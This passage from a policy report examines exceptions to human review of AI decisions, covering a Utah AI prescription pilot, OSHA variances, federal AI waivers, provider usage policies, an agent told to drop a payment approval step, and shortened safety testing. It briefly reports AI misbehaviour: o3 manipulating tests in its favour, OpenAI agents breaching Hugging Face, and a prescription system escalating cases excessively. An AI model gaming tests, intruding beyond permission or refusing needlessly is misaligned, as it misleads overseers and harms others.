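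The best-known use of this approach was by NuScale, an American company that designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The ordinary staffing rule did not cover such a plant. NuScale tested its crews in a simulator, and the NRC first accepted a minimum of six licensed operators and then, in 2021, a plan with three. NuScale mainly argued that operators had less to do because the reactors could shut down and cool themselves without help. In terms of Naito's capacity condition, the company reduced the work for each reactor before it reduced the crew.

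No NuScale plant was running when the NRC approved the smaller crew, so the evidence came from simulated emergencies. These tests could miss emergencies that nobody had thought to simulate, but the alternative was to learn from accidents. The NRC still relies on the guidance, and in March 2026 it issued *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* to help its staff review staffing plans under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules.

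The benefits office could run a similar exercise with old files. It would recreate its worst likely week, with a new application form, 50% more cases and two reviewers off sick, and count how many seeded errors the smaller team caught. A test on an ordinary week would provide little evidence of whether the team can cope when the AI system starts to fail.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to reduce human review in stages. On 6 January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The agreement lasts 12 months and covers about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. Supporters cite shortages of health care providers and the cost of appointments, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

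A physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, according to Healthesystems. Later checks cover only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. Fortune (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second phase.

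By the rule of three, 250 patients without a harmful error would show only that the true rate of harmful errors is probably below 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 harmed. If the threshold of 250 applies to each category, so does the 1.2% bound, which is more useful because a system could be safe with blood pressure tablets and poor with antidepressants. If the next 1,000 patients also have no harmful errors, the bound falls to 0.24%, although in that phase a patient may have taken the tablets before a physician sees a mistake.

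Results from the first five months appeared in May. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate, which is a generous measure because it includes renewals that one physician doubted. In the other 3%, neither physician was satisfied, and without review those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. However, a request for more information isn't proof of harm, and the state says the disagreements reported to it carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

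The system seems to err on the side of caution. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations excessive. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the agreement rates from the first five months will be for a system patients no longer use, and the count of clean cases should start again.

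Doctronic's own physicians supplied these results from a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. That weakens the argument from provider shortages, which depends on what care patients would otherwise get, as it did for the remote clinic that had no eye specialist.

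Utah's 11-doctor Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the AI prescription system immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted or notified its members before the state authorised the system, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

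The department's reply answers the claim that patients were in danger in April well, but it doesn't cover what happens when the review stops. Seven months after the agreement, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which gives doctors outside the company a chance to influence the next step.

### Who judges, and what brings the reviewer back

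| Case | Who produced the evidence | Who judged it | What brings back the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Researchers with public and charity funding | Scientific reviewers, then screening programmes | A risk score of 10 sends the mammogram to a second radiologist |
| Single-pilot cruise | Researchers hired by the regulator | EASA | The second pilot never left; under the proposal, the pilot flying would wake the other |
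| Nuclear control rooms | The company asking for a smaller crew | The NRC | The ordinary staffing rule applies unless the NRC accepts an alternative |
| Utah prescriptions | Doctronic's physicians, with a state review under way | Utah's AI office | The AI system or a pharmacist refers a case to a physician; the state can change the pilot |

Evidence produced by the operator is tolerable if the reviewer knows the work well enough to find faults in that evidence, as the NRC does with control rooms. Utah's arrangement was weaker at the start because the company's own physicians graded its system and the state's medical board had no say.

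Human review can be restored for a single case or for all cases. Most entries in the table concern a single case, such as one mammogram or one prescription. They don't help if the AI system doesn't detect its own failure, so the review body also needs a way to restore human review for all cases.

For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for years granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. In September 2026 it announced that it would end them, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*. It had found incomplete training records and falsified checks, and 13 of 14 exemption holders in one group had lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. Over 18 years, these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents about twice as often as similar models certified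 for one pilot. The models differ in other ways, so the lack of a second pilot may not explain the whole gap. But the FAA only began its in-depth review in 2024, and a fixed limit on accidents or missing records might have made it act sooner.

The benefits office could write down such a limit before it reduces review. Suppose 0.8% of its finished decisions contain a harmful error, and experts recheck a random 1,000 each month, which takes 100 hours. They should find about 8 harmful errors. The office could agree to restore review in any month when they find 15 or more. If the error rate stayed at 0.8%, a false alarm would occur in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate doubled, the experts would have a 63% chance of reaching the limit in the first month and an 86% chance of reaching it within two.

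The office would then need reviewers, and it may have moved them to other work or let them go. If it can't get them back quickly, it can still keep its promise by giving the AI system fewer cases.

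## Temporary exceptions and who may grant them

Since 1970, American workplace safety law has allowed employers temporary exceptions to its standards. It accepts a shortage of qualified staff as a reason, but not a shortage of money.

### OSHA's variances

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, calls its exceptions variances. The part of the 1970 Act reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* lets an employer apply for a temporary variance if it can't meet a new standard by the date it takes effect. The reason must be that professional or technical staff, materials or equipment are unavailable, or that the employer can't finish building work in time. The employer must also be taking "all available steps" to protect its workers in the meantime and have an effective programme for complying as quickly as practicable.

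In its application, the employer gives a date for each protective step, says when it expects to comply, and supports its claim with statements from qualified people who have firsthand knowledge of the facts. It must also tell its workers about the application and their right to ask for a hearing. If OSHA agrees, it issues an order prescribing the methods the employer must use during the variance, and publishes its reasons.

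A temporary variance lasts for one year or for the time the employer needs to comply, whichever is shorter. The employer can renew it at most twice, must apply at least 90 days before it expires, and must meet the same conditions each time. The Act limits an interim renewal to 180 days but sets no limit on a full one. If a full renewal can also last up to a year, the variance can last at most three years in total.

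OSHA does not accept being unable to afford compliance as a reason for a temporary or permanent variance. A shortage of staff can be hard to distinguish from a shortage of money, since an employer that can't find an engineer at $50 an hour might find one at $90. But a shortage of engineers often ends on a date the regulator can plan for, such as when a contractor becomes free. An employer that can't afford to comply this year may be no better off next year, so its temporary variance would tend to become permanent.

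Many AI operators would also fail OSHA's test because temporary variances cover only new standards, and the employer must apply before the standard takes effect. An office that has reviewed its decisions for ten years and then loses its reviewers would need a permanent variance. To get one, it would have to prove that its alternative protects people at least as well, with the kind of evidence the Swedish mammogram trial produced. Because reviewers may resign at any point, a review body for AI could be more flexible about timing and still require the protective steps, the plan and the end date.

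### Writing the terms

The rural clinic that could not recruit a radiologist got a six-month exception for the 180 X-rays a month that a remote service can't yet read. Its written permission might contain these terms:

| Term | The clinic's exception |
|---|---|
| Requirement suspended | A radiologist confirms the AI reading before the patient gets a result, for 180 X-rays a month |
| Reason | Eight months of failed recruitment above the local rate, and replies from four remote services |
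| Compensating measures | A family doctor's opinion the same day, a hospital reading within three weeks, and a written warning that the result is provisional |
| Plan to comply | A signed contract for the remote service to read every X-ray from month seven |
| End date | The last day of month six, with no further decision needed |
| Monitoring | A monthly count of serious problems that the AI system missed and the hospital found |
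| Revocation | Five such misses, or any month without a count |
| Publication | The reasons and terms, on the clinic's website and in its waiting room |

The limit of five comes from the clinic's own test, in which the AI system missed 5 of the 90 serious problems in a year's 3,600 X-rays. At that rate, the system would miss one or two of the roughly 27 serious problems expected in six months' 1,080 unconfirmed X-rays, and the chance of it missing five or more would be less than 2%. The clinic should recall each patient as soon as the hospital finds a miss, whatever the total.

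A fixed end date is most useful if the plan fails. Suppose the remote service pulls out in month four. An exception that lasts "until a radiologist is available" could then continue for years without anyone having to act. With a fixed date, the clinic has to apply again or return to the slower process, in which those patients wait for the hospital's reading before they get a result.

### Card payments and equivalent protection

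The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies enforce through contracts with businesses that handle card data, allows companies to depart from its requirements for reasons that OSHA would refuse. A company that can't meet a requirement as written because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint can use a "compensating control" instead. Cost can presumably count as a business constraint.

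The standard is much stricter about the replacement, which must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence and deal with any extra risk the change creates. It must also go beyond what the standard already requires, and it can't make up for a task the company failed to do in the past. The company records the constraint, the risk and its tests of the replacement on a worksheet, and an assessor examines them again each year.

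The rule that a replacement must go beyond existing duties would be useful for AI safeguards. A benefits office that wants to drop review might offer its appeals process as the replacement. If the law already requires appeals, applicants would gain nothing to make up for the review they lose.

PCI DSS therefore lets a company replace one protection with an equivalent one, but doesn't let it operate for a year with less protection. A company that can't afford any equivalent gets no exemption. The main weakness is that many small businesses assess their own compliance, and larger ones usually pay their assessors.

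### Waivers for American federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular AI application. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The finding must be based on a risk assessment of that system in its context.

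The officer has to recertify each waiver every year, reassess it when conditions change significantly, and report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must also publish a summary, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for summaries of active waivers. If an agency keeps an AI use secret, it must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

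M-25-21 doesn't require a waiver to have an end date, a plan to comply or any compensating controls. For hiring, a memo from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), partly fills this gap. It includes optional model text for a waiver request, with spaces for the waiver's duration and compensating controls. The suggested controls include human review, sampling and performance monitoring. An agency short of reviewers can't offer human review, and monitoring wouldn't count under the PCI DSS rule because M-25-21 already requires it.

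| | OSHA temporary variance | PCI DSS compensating control | M-25-21 waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reason | Staff, materials or equipment unavailable, or building work unfinished | Documented technical or business constraint | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations |
| Protection meanwhile | All available steps | Equivalent to the original | None specified |
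| Time limit | Up to one year, with at most two renewals | None, but a yearly assessment | None, but yearly recertification |
| Who decides | The regulator | An assessor, or the company if it assesses itself | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| Voice for those at risk | Notice and a chance of a hearing | None | A public summary afterwards |

M-25-21 also exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency should still follow the minimum practices "where practicable". OSHA is stricter about experiments on workers, requiring signed consent from each volunteer, who must know the risks and be free to leave.

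M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could use a pilot as a waiver that never expires. The benefits office could reasonably call a three-month trial on 2,000 decisions a pilot, but not an open-ended programme that handles 20,000 decisions a month.

### Is a staff shortage an "unacceptable impediment"?

Suppose the invented benefits office were a federal agency and asked for a waiver for the 8,000 monthly decisions it can't review.

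On a broad reading of M-25-21, the office qualifies for a temporary exception because paying benefits is a critical operation. The office would have to take staff away from urgent claims to find 800 more reviewer hours, and it would have to delay payments if it stopped using the AI system. M-25-21 doesn't exclude cost as a reason or require agencies to explain why they are short of staff, and it directs them to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks.

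On a narrow reading, a waiver is available only if the requirement itself creates the impediment, and here the staff shortage creates it. The office can comply by using the AI system on fewer cases. That would be slower, but not every delay is unacceptable. M-25-21 also tells agencies to allocate appropriate resources to the changes it requires, and to stop using AI if they can't properly reduce its risks. These instructions would have little effect if every understaffed agency qualified for a waiver.

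The narrow reading fits the text better, though it would still allow some waivers. After a hurricane, an agency might receive 50,000 emergency claims in a week while the only people who could review AI-recommended payments are busy finding shelter for families. A waiver that lasted a few weeks and covered only payment approvals would make sense. The narrow reading is also less strict than it seems, because M-25-21 requires oversight "suitable" for the use, which doesn't have to mean that a person reads every file.

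A department-wide shortage like the one Rojas described in Will's report would not be enough to justify an exception on either reading, because the chief AI officer has to assess a particular system rather than a whole department's staffing.

M-25-21 also leaves open whether an agency can rely on a shortage it created, for example by dismissing its reviewers. According to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, the civil rights office at the US health department listed "staffing shortages" as the problem its ChatGPT and Copilot pilots were meant to solve. The department had moved to dismiss thousands of employees over the previous year. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the problem was "maybe of their own making". The office wanted the tools for legal research and correspondence, and did not say it was dropping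 a safeguard.

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so nobody outside government can use it to challenge an exception. In practice, a shortage justifies an exception if the chief AI officer decides that it does.

### Who should decide

M-25-21 makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI adoption as well as for compliance with the minimum practices. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes their redefined role as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

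Giving one person both jobs has some advantages. The officer knows the systems, can see what the agency would lose without a waiver and can decide quickly. M-25-21 forbids the officer to delegate waiver decisions to subordinates, so it is clear who is responsible. But if superiors judge the officer by how much AI the agency adopts, the officer has a reason to grant waivers and may, in good faith, give too much weight to the benefits of adoption.

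M-25-21 requires independent review of a system's impact assessment, but not of waivers. The reviewer must be someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments. When granting a waiver, the chief AI officer has to coordinate with "other relevant officials" but doesn't need their approval. The agency's AI governance board includes people responsible for privacy and civil rights, but M-25-21 gives it no vote on waivers. OMB receives a report afterwards.

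Some agencies set their own limits on waivers. According to National Law Review, the National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances". By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) revised directive allows waivers even for uses it prohibits. MeriTalk reports that DHS still bans denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI output. Its chief AI officer can now waive that ban if no law or governmentwide policy prevents it, but must document the technical and operational reasons. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the waiver provision alarmed experts.

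The budget holder is also a poor choice to grant exceptions. If the benefits office's finance director refuses one, she has to find $32,000 a month for the missing reviewer hours, but if she approves it, the $144,000 of harm those hours would prevent at the 2% error rate never appears in her accounts. She should supply the figures, and someone whose budget wouldn't gain from an exception should decide.

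An independent body may instead refuse too often or take months to reply, because it loses nothing by refusing. OSHA's interim orders partly address this by letting an employer operate while OSHA considers its request. For a permanent variance, OSHA grants an interim order only after finding that the order will protect workers at least as well as the standard. An AI review body could set itself a 30-day deadline and meanwhile allow only arrangements it can quickly reverse.

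A small operator with nobody independent on its staff could ask a professional body, or a similar operator elsewhere, to judge its request. Two operators that approve each other's requests might become too friendly, so a third should sometimes judge them instead.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Around 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their lists of AI uses. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in force, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so M-25-21 did not require the minimum practices for it anyway.

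Some agencies met the deadline or stopped using the AI. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and returned four others to development or retired them.

Other agencies were late or published entries that did not match their claims. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its list showed that independent review was incomplete and monitoring was still under development. The State Department gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates. Homeland Security had been through more than 50 days of a partial government shutdown, though Darrell West of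 Brookings said this did not excuse missing a deadline that agencies had known about for a year.

The inspector general who oversees the US tax agency examined five of the agency's high-impact AI uses and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The agency agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. M-25-21 doesn't allow an agency to keep running a high-impact system that lacks a required practice unless the system is covered by a waiver or is part of a valid pilot. An agency that does so anyway is in effect giving itself an extension, without the written reason and yearly check that come with a waiver.

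The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies can afford the safeguards. Some agencies complied, but others were late or decided that the requirements did not apply.

### How reclassification avoids a waiver

The minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI. If an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, it needs no waiver, so it doesn't have to justify skipping a practice, report a waiver to OMB or recertify one each year.

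M-25-21 presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as deciding benefit claims or detecting fraud. To reclassify one of these uses, an official must give the chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary. The agency must show that the use falls outside the definition of high-impact, but it doesn't have to show that people are safe without the required practices.

Many reclassifications are probably correct. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, which people often use for ordinary office work. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM's chief information officer said agencies were too often treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Changing a label near a deadline also proves little, because agencies would naturally check old labels then.

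The scale of reclassification is hard to judge. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies classed 12% of about 3,600 AI uses, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They classed another 110 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", often explaining that the AI output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is clearer, but it would cover many more systems and require more staff to check them.

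DHS published an updated list in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes:

- Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted the entries about safeguards.
- For a visa database, DHS explained that the tool works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.
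- Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and added information about its safeguards.

OMB's reporting guidance may explain the deletions, because it requires those entries only for high-impact uses in full deployment. But the guidance doesn't explain why a working tool became a pilot again. Drivers also can't easily opt out of having their number plates read.

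The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, shows why someone outside a programme should check whether its use of AI is correctly labelled high-impact. The agency ran a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers did not consider the pilot high-impact, but the agency's inspector general did. The agency had not yet convened its AI governance board. The SBA later agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

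An operator short of reviewers will find it hard to use this route honestly. Under OPM's test, AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision when an official conducts an independent review. If the operator drops its reviewers, or they start approving files unread, the use becomes high-impact again. Under Kupor's model text, the agency is to revisit its classification if audits show that the review isn't working as documented. A review body should ask for that audit whenever a reclassification depends on human review.

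### Postponing the rule for everyone

A government can also give every operator more time to comply. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits or screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

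The argument for postponement was that much of the system supporting the Act wasn't ready. The technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late, and several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it. Individual exceptions suit operators with unusual problems, but here thousands of operators shared the same problem. Handling their requests separately would have used up the regulators' time and favoured companies with good lawyers.

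However, postponement gives extra time to companies that don't need it. A bank that hired reviewers for 2026 now competes with one that waited, and another delay would reward waiting again. Late standards also make only some duties harder to meet. A company may need a standard to know how to test accuracy, but it doesn't need one to assign a trained person to oversee a system.

People affected by AI systems used in benefits and hiring lose the protection of these duties for 16 months, and operators do not have to provide compensating measures. Other laws still protect these people, including the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. But a later start also leaves more systems outside the rules, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

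The EU could have postponed only the duties that depend on missing standards and kept simple ones such as human oversight and record-keeping. That would have cost operators more and made the law more complicated, but fewer people would have lost protection because of missing standards that had little to do with their case.

### When exceptions outlive their reasons

An exception for a staff shortage can make the shortage worse. While the exception lasts, the operator saves the missing reviewers' wages. The finance department may then abolish the vacant posts because the office has managed without them, which gives the operator a stronger claim to be short of staff when the exception is due for renewal. Yearly recertification under M-25-21 doesn't prevent this, because the shortage remains real as long as nobody hires.

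A plan with dates shows when the office is falling behind. If each new reviewer provides 140 hours a month, the benefits office needs six to cover its 800-hour shortfall. It could promise to hire two every four months and finish within a year. Each pair could review 2,800 decisions a month, so if the office missed a date, it would use the AI system for that many fewer decisions instead of asking for more time. OSHA's limit of two renewals is a useful last resort, but without dates like these an employer could wait until the final year to act.

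Compensating measures also tend to lapse, because the staff who should check them are usually the ones in short supply. Falsified checks helped end the exemptions for single-pilot Cessna jets. In the benefits office, a manager with a growing queue will be tempted to skip the monthly recheck of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions. The exception should therefore end automatically if the monthly recheck figures don't arrive.

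The figures also need checking. For each exception, a review body could pick 50 of the rechecked files each month and read them itself, which takes five hours at six minutes a file. With 40 exceptions, that would be 200 hours a month, more than a single full-time reviewer can work. A review body that can't spare the time should grant fewer exceptions.

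## How AI companies answer such claims from customers and from themselves

An operator's review body might grant an exception that the operator's AI provider forbids. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a usage policy that customers must follow, and all three require some human involvement when a customer uses AI for important decisions about people. None of the policies exempts operators that are small or short of money.

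### The providers' rules

The most detailed rule is in the version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026. The policy lists 11 high-risk areas, including credit, housing, employment and public benefits. In these areas, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" an AI recommendation before the operator acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output and the authority to change it. The operator must also tell the person affected that it used AI.

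Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the new version on 8 October, describes most of the changes as clarifications. But the requirements for high-risk recommendations now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's models for them. In 2025 they applied only where consumers saw the output, not to dealings between businesses.

Anthropic doesn't require review before an operator acts on some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as granting or continuing a public benefit. This could solve the hypothetical benefits office's problem. Suppose 15,000 of its 20,000 monthly decisions give applicants everything they asked for, and the other 5,000 refuse a claim, reduce a payment or attach conditions. Reviewing those 5,000 would take 500 of the 1,200 hours the office has available.

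The office should spend some of the remaining 700 hours on the approvals, because an approval can still be wrong. If the AI system misreads a payslip and awards $300 to someone entitled to $400, the office may record it as a full approval. If the system awards too much, the office may later demand the money back.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, with no exemption for favourable decisions. On a strict reading, the benefits office would have to review all 20,000 decisions. But OpenAI doesn't define human review, so an operator could argue that looking quickly at each file, or even checking a sample, is enough.

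Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed on 17 December 2024, has a narrower rule. It forbids customers to automate decisions "without human supervision" when those decisions materially harm people's rights in fields such as social welfare. "Supervision" might mean monitoring the system as a whole rather than reading each case.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
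| In force | Since 12 November 2026 | Since 20 November 2026 | Last changed 17 December 2024 |
| Human role | Qualified person reviews before the decision takes effect | "Human review", not defined | "Human supervision", not defined |
| Favourable decisions | Some exempt from review | No exemption | Outside the rule, which covers only detrimental decisions |
| Exemption for cost or size | None | None | None |
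| Possible exceptions | Contracts with some government customers | Case by case, for specific partners | Several grounds, including substantial public benefit |
| Penalties | Warning, limits, suspension or loss of access | Loss of access or other penalties | Limits on AI products or the whole account after repeated violations |

An operator that asks for an exception needs grounds other than its budget. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards would apply and what the partner promises about compliance. Any exception covers only that partner and that use. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences customers also let them apply for looser automatic blocking, but don't waive human review.

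Google may make an exception where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". This is close to a proportionality claim, and the remote clinic with no eye specialist might qualify. Under Anthropic's policy, the clinic would need someone qualified to review each AI reading before the patient relied on it. One of its own doctors might be able to do this, but only if she had enough training to judge eye photographs.

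### What a provider can enforce

A provider can cut off a customer that breaks these rules, but it will struggle to detect when a customer skips review. It can see the requests a customer sends to the AI model and the answers that come back, but usually not what the customer does with those answers. An office that approves every file unread may therefore look the same to the provider as one that reads them all.

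Providers mostly describe enforcement against misuse that leaves traces in the requests. Anthropic's October announcement mentions state media outlets and commercial firms that used its models to run fake accounts. Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists fraud and attempts to get around safety filters among its examples of what Google looks for, but not missing supervision. OpenAI and Google let customers appeal against enforcement. None of the three policies gives the number of customers penalised for skipping human review.

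Providers also have a financial reason not to scrutinize customers closely. If the benefits office limits its AI system to the 12,000 decisions it can review, it buys 40% less from the provider than if it runs all 20,000. A scandal could cost the provider more than that, but the provider would lose the sales immediately and may never face a scandal. A customer that loses access can switch to a model it runs on its own computers, where no provider can see how it is used.

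The usage policies are therefore a poor replacement for a review body. They may be more useful inside the operator, where a manager can tell a finance director who wants to drop review that doing so would breach a contract.

### When an AI agent receives the claim

An operator can also write its staffing argument into an AI agent's instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to respond to instructions.

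The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator doesn't state one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Claude should refuse sufficiently harmful instructions whatever the reason.

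The Model Spec puts OpenAI's root-level rules first, then instructions from the developer (usually the operator), then instructions from the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a revision that left this order essentially unchanged. Models should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and check with people who might not endorse their own request after thinking it over. If someone insists on a bad decision, the model should warn them but not substitute its own judgment.

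Suppose a housing charity uses an AI agent to pay landlords and suppliers. The finance officer must approve any payment above $5,000. Someone then writes in the agent's instructions that the charity has laid off the finance officer, so the agent should switch off the approval step and make all payments directly.

This instruction has a plausible business reason under the constitution, since charities do lay people off and managers may change their own procedures. If the officer had only checked newsletters for spelling mistakes, the agent could drop the step. But money sent to a fraudster's account rarely comes back, and a tenant whose rent goes missing could lose her home. The constitution also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for a person is most likely to be worth the delay, so it supports asking first.

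The Model Spec supports much the same response. According to thezvi, it now tells models to support human oversight and to flag evidence that it is compromised. The loss of the only approver seems to count as such evidence, although that section may mainly concern people's control over the model rather than a charity's payment rules. The revision also bars models from delegating to get around a restriction, so the agent shouldn't ask a second agent to approve the payments. But the Spec also calls for respecting human decisions, which suggests that the agent should usually comply if the charity's director knows the risk and confirms the change.

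The agent can't verify whether the officer has left, whether the person who wrote the new line had the authority to write it, or whether that person was an intruder. An automatic reply from the officer's address could mean a layoff or a holiday. The agent may not have information on whether the charity's auditors or funders require two people to handle large payments. It also can't determine whether the bank runs its own check that would make the officer's approval unnecessary.

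For these reasons, the agent should refer the request to an accountable person, such as the charity's director, rather than refuse it. The director can find out things the agent can't, and she will be responsible for the result. If the agent refused, it would be deciding how the charity runs its finances, and rent might go unpaid. While it waits for her answer, the agent should continue with payments below $5,000, hold the larger ones, and send her a list of the held payments with their due dates. It should ask her to name a new approver or confirm that she wants to remove the approval step.

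Working out the hours also makes the request less convincing. If the charity makes 40 payments a month above $5,000 and each takes five minutes to check, the checks take about three hours and 20 minutes a month. The charity has lost an approver, but it can almost certainly appoint another.

Referral can fail too. If the director never replies, holding the payments has the same effect as a refusal, so the charity should name a deputy in advance. If she ordered the layoff to hide a fraud, the agent will be asking the wrong person. An agent that refers every small doubt to her will cause the approval fatigue that Claude Code's auto mode is meant to reduce.

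The charity also shouldn't rely on either document, because AI models don't always behave as their developers intend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts. It would be safer to have the bank require a second person's login for payments above $5,000, so that the agent couldn't switch off the approval step.

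### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

AI companies face the same pressure as their customers. Each new model needs testing before release, which takes skilled people and time, and a competitor may release first.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that month than it had for the earlier o1. METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and expected that it could have drawn higher scores from the models with more effort.

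A hurried test of a model's dangerous abilities tends to make the model look safer than it is, because testers may run out of time before they find out what it can do. Similarly, an overloaded benefits office looks more accurate than it is when its monthly error count falls because its reviewers are catching fewer errors.

OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. It later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and final release candidates. This answers any suggestion that they tested only an unfinished model, but not the complaint about testing time. OpenAI could settle that complaint by publishing when each tester got access and how many hours each test took.

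In the same month, OpenAI added a line to its safety framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

The clause makes most sense for harm that depends on whether a dangerous ability is available anywhere. If a rival's unprotected model already explains how to make a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, because some of the people they stop will use the rival's model. That is a legitimate proportionality argument, although a second unprotected model would still give those people another source of help. But the argument doesn't work for harm that a company's own agents cause. If OpenAI's agents break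 into another company's computers, a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the damage.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

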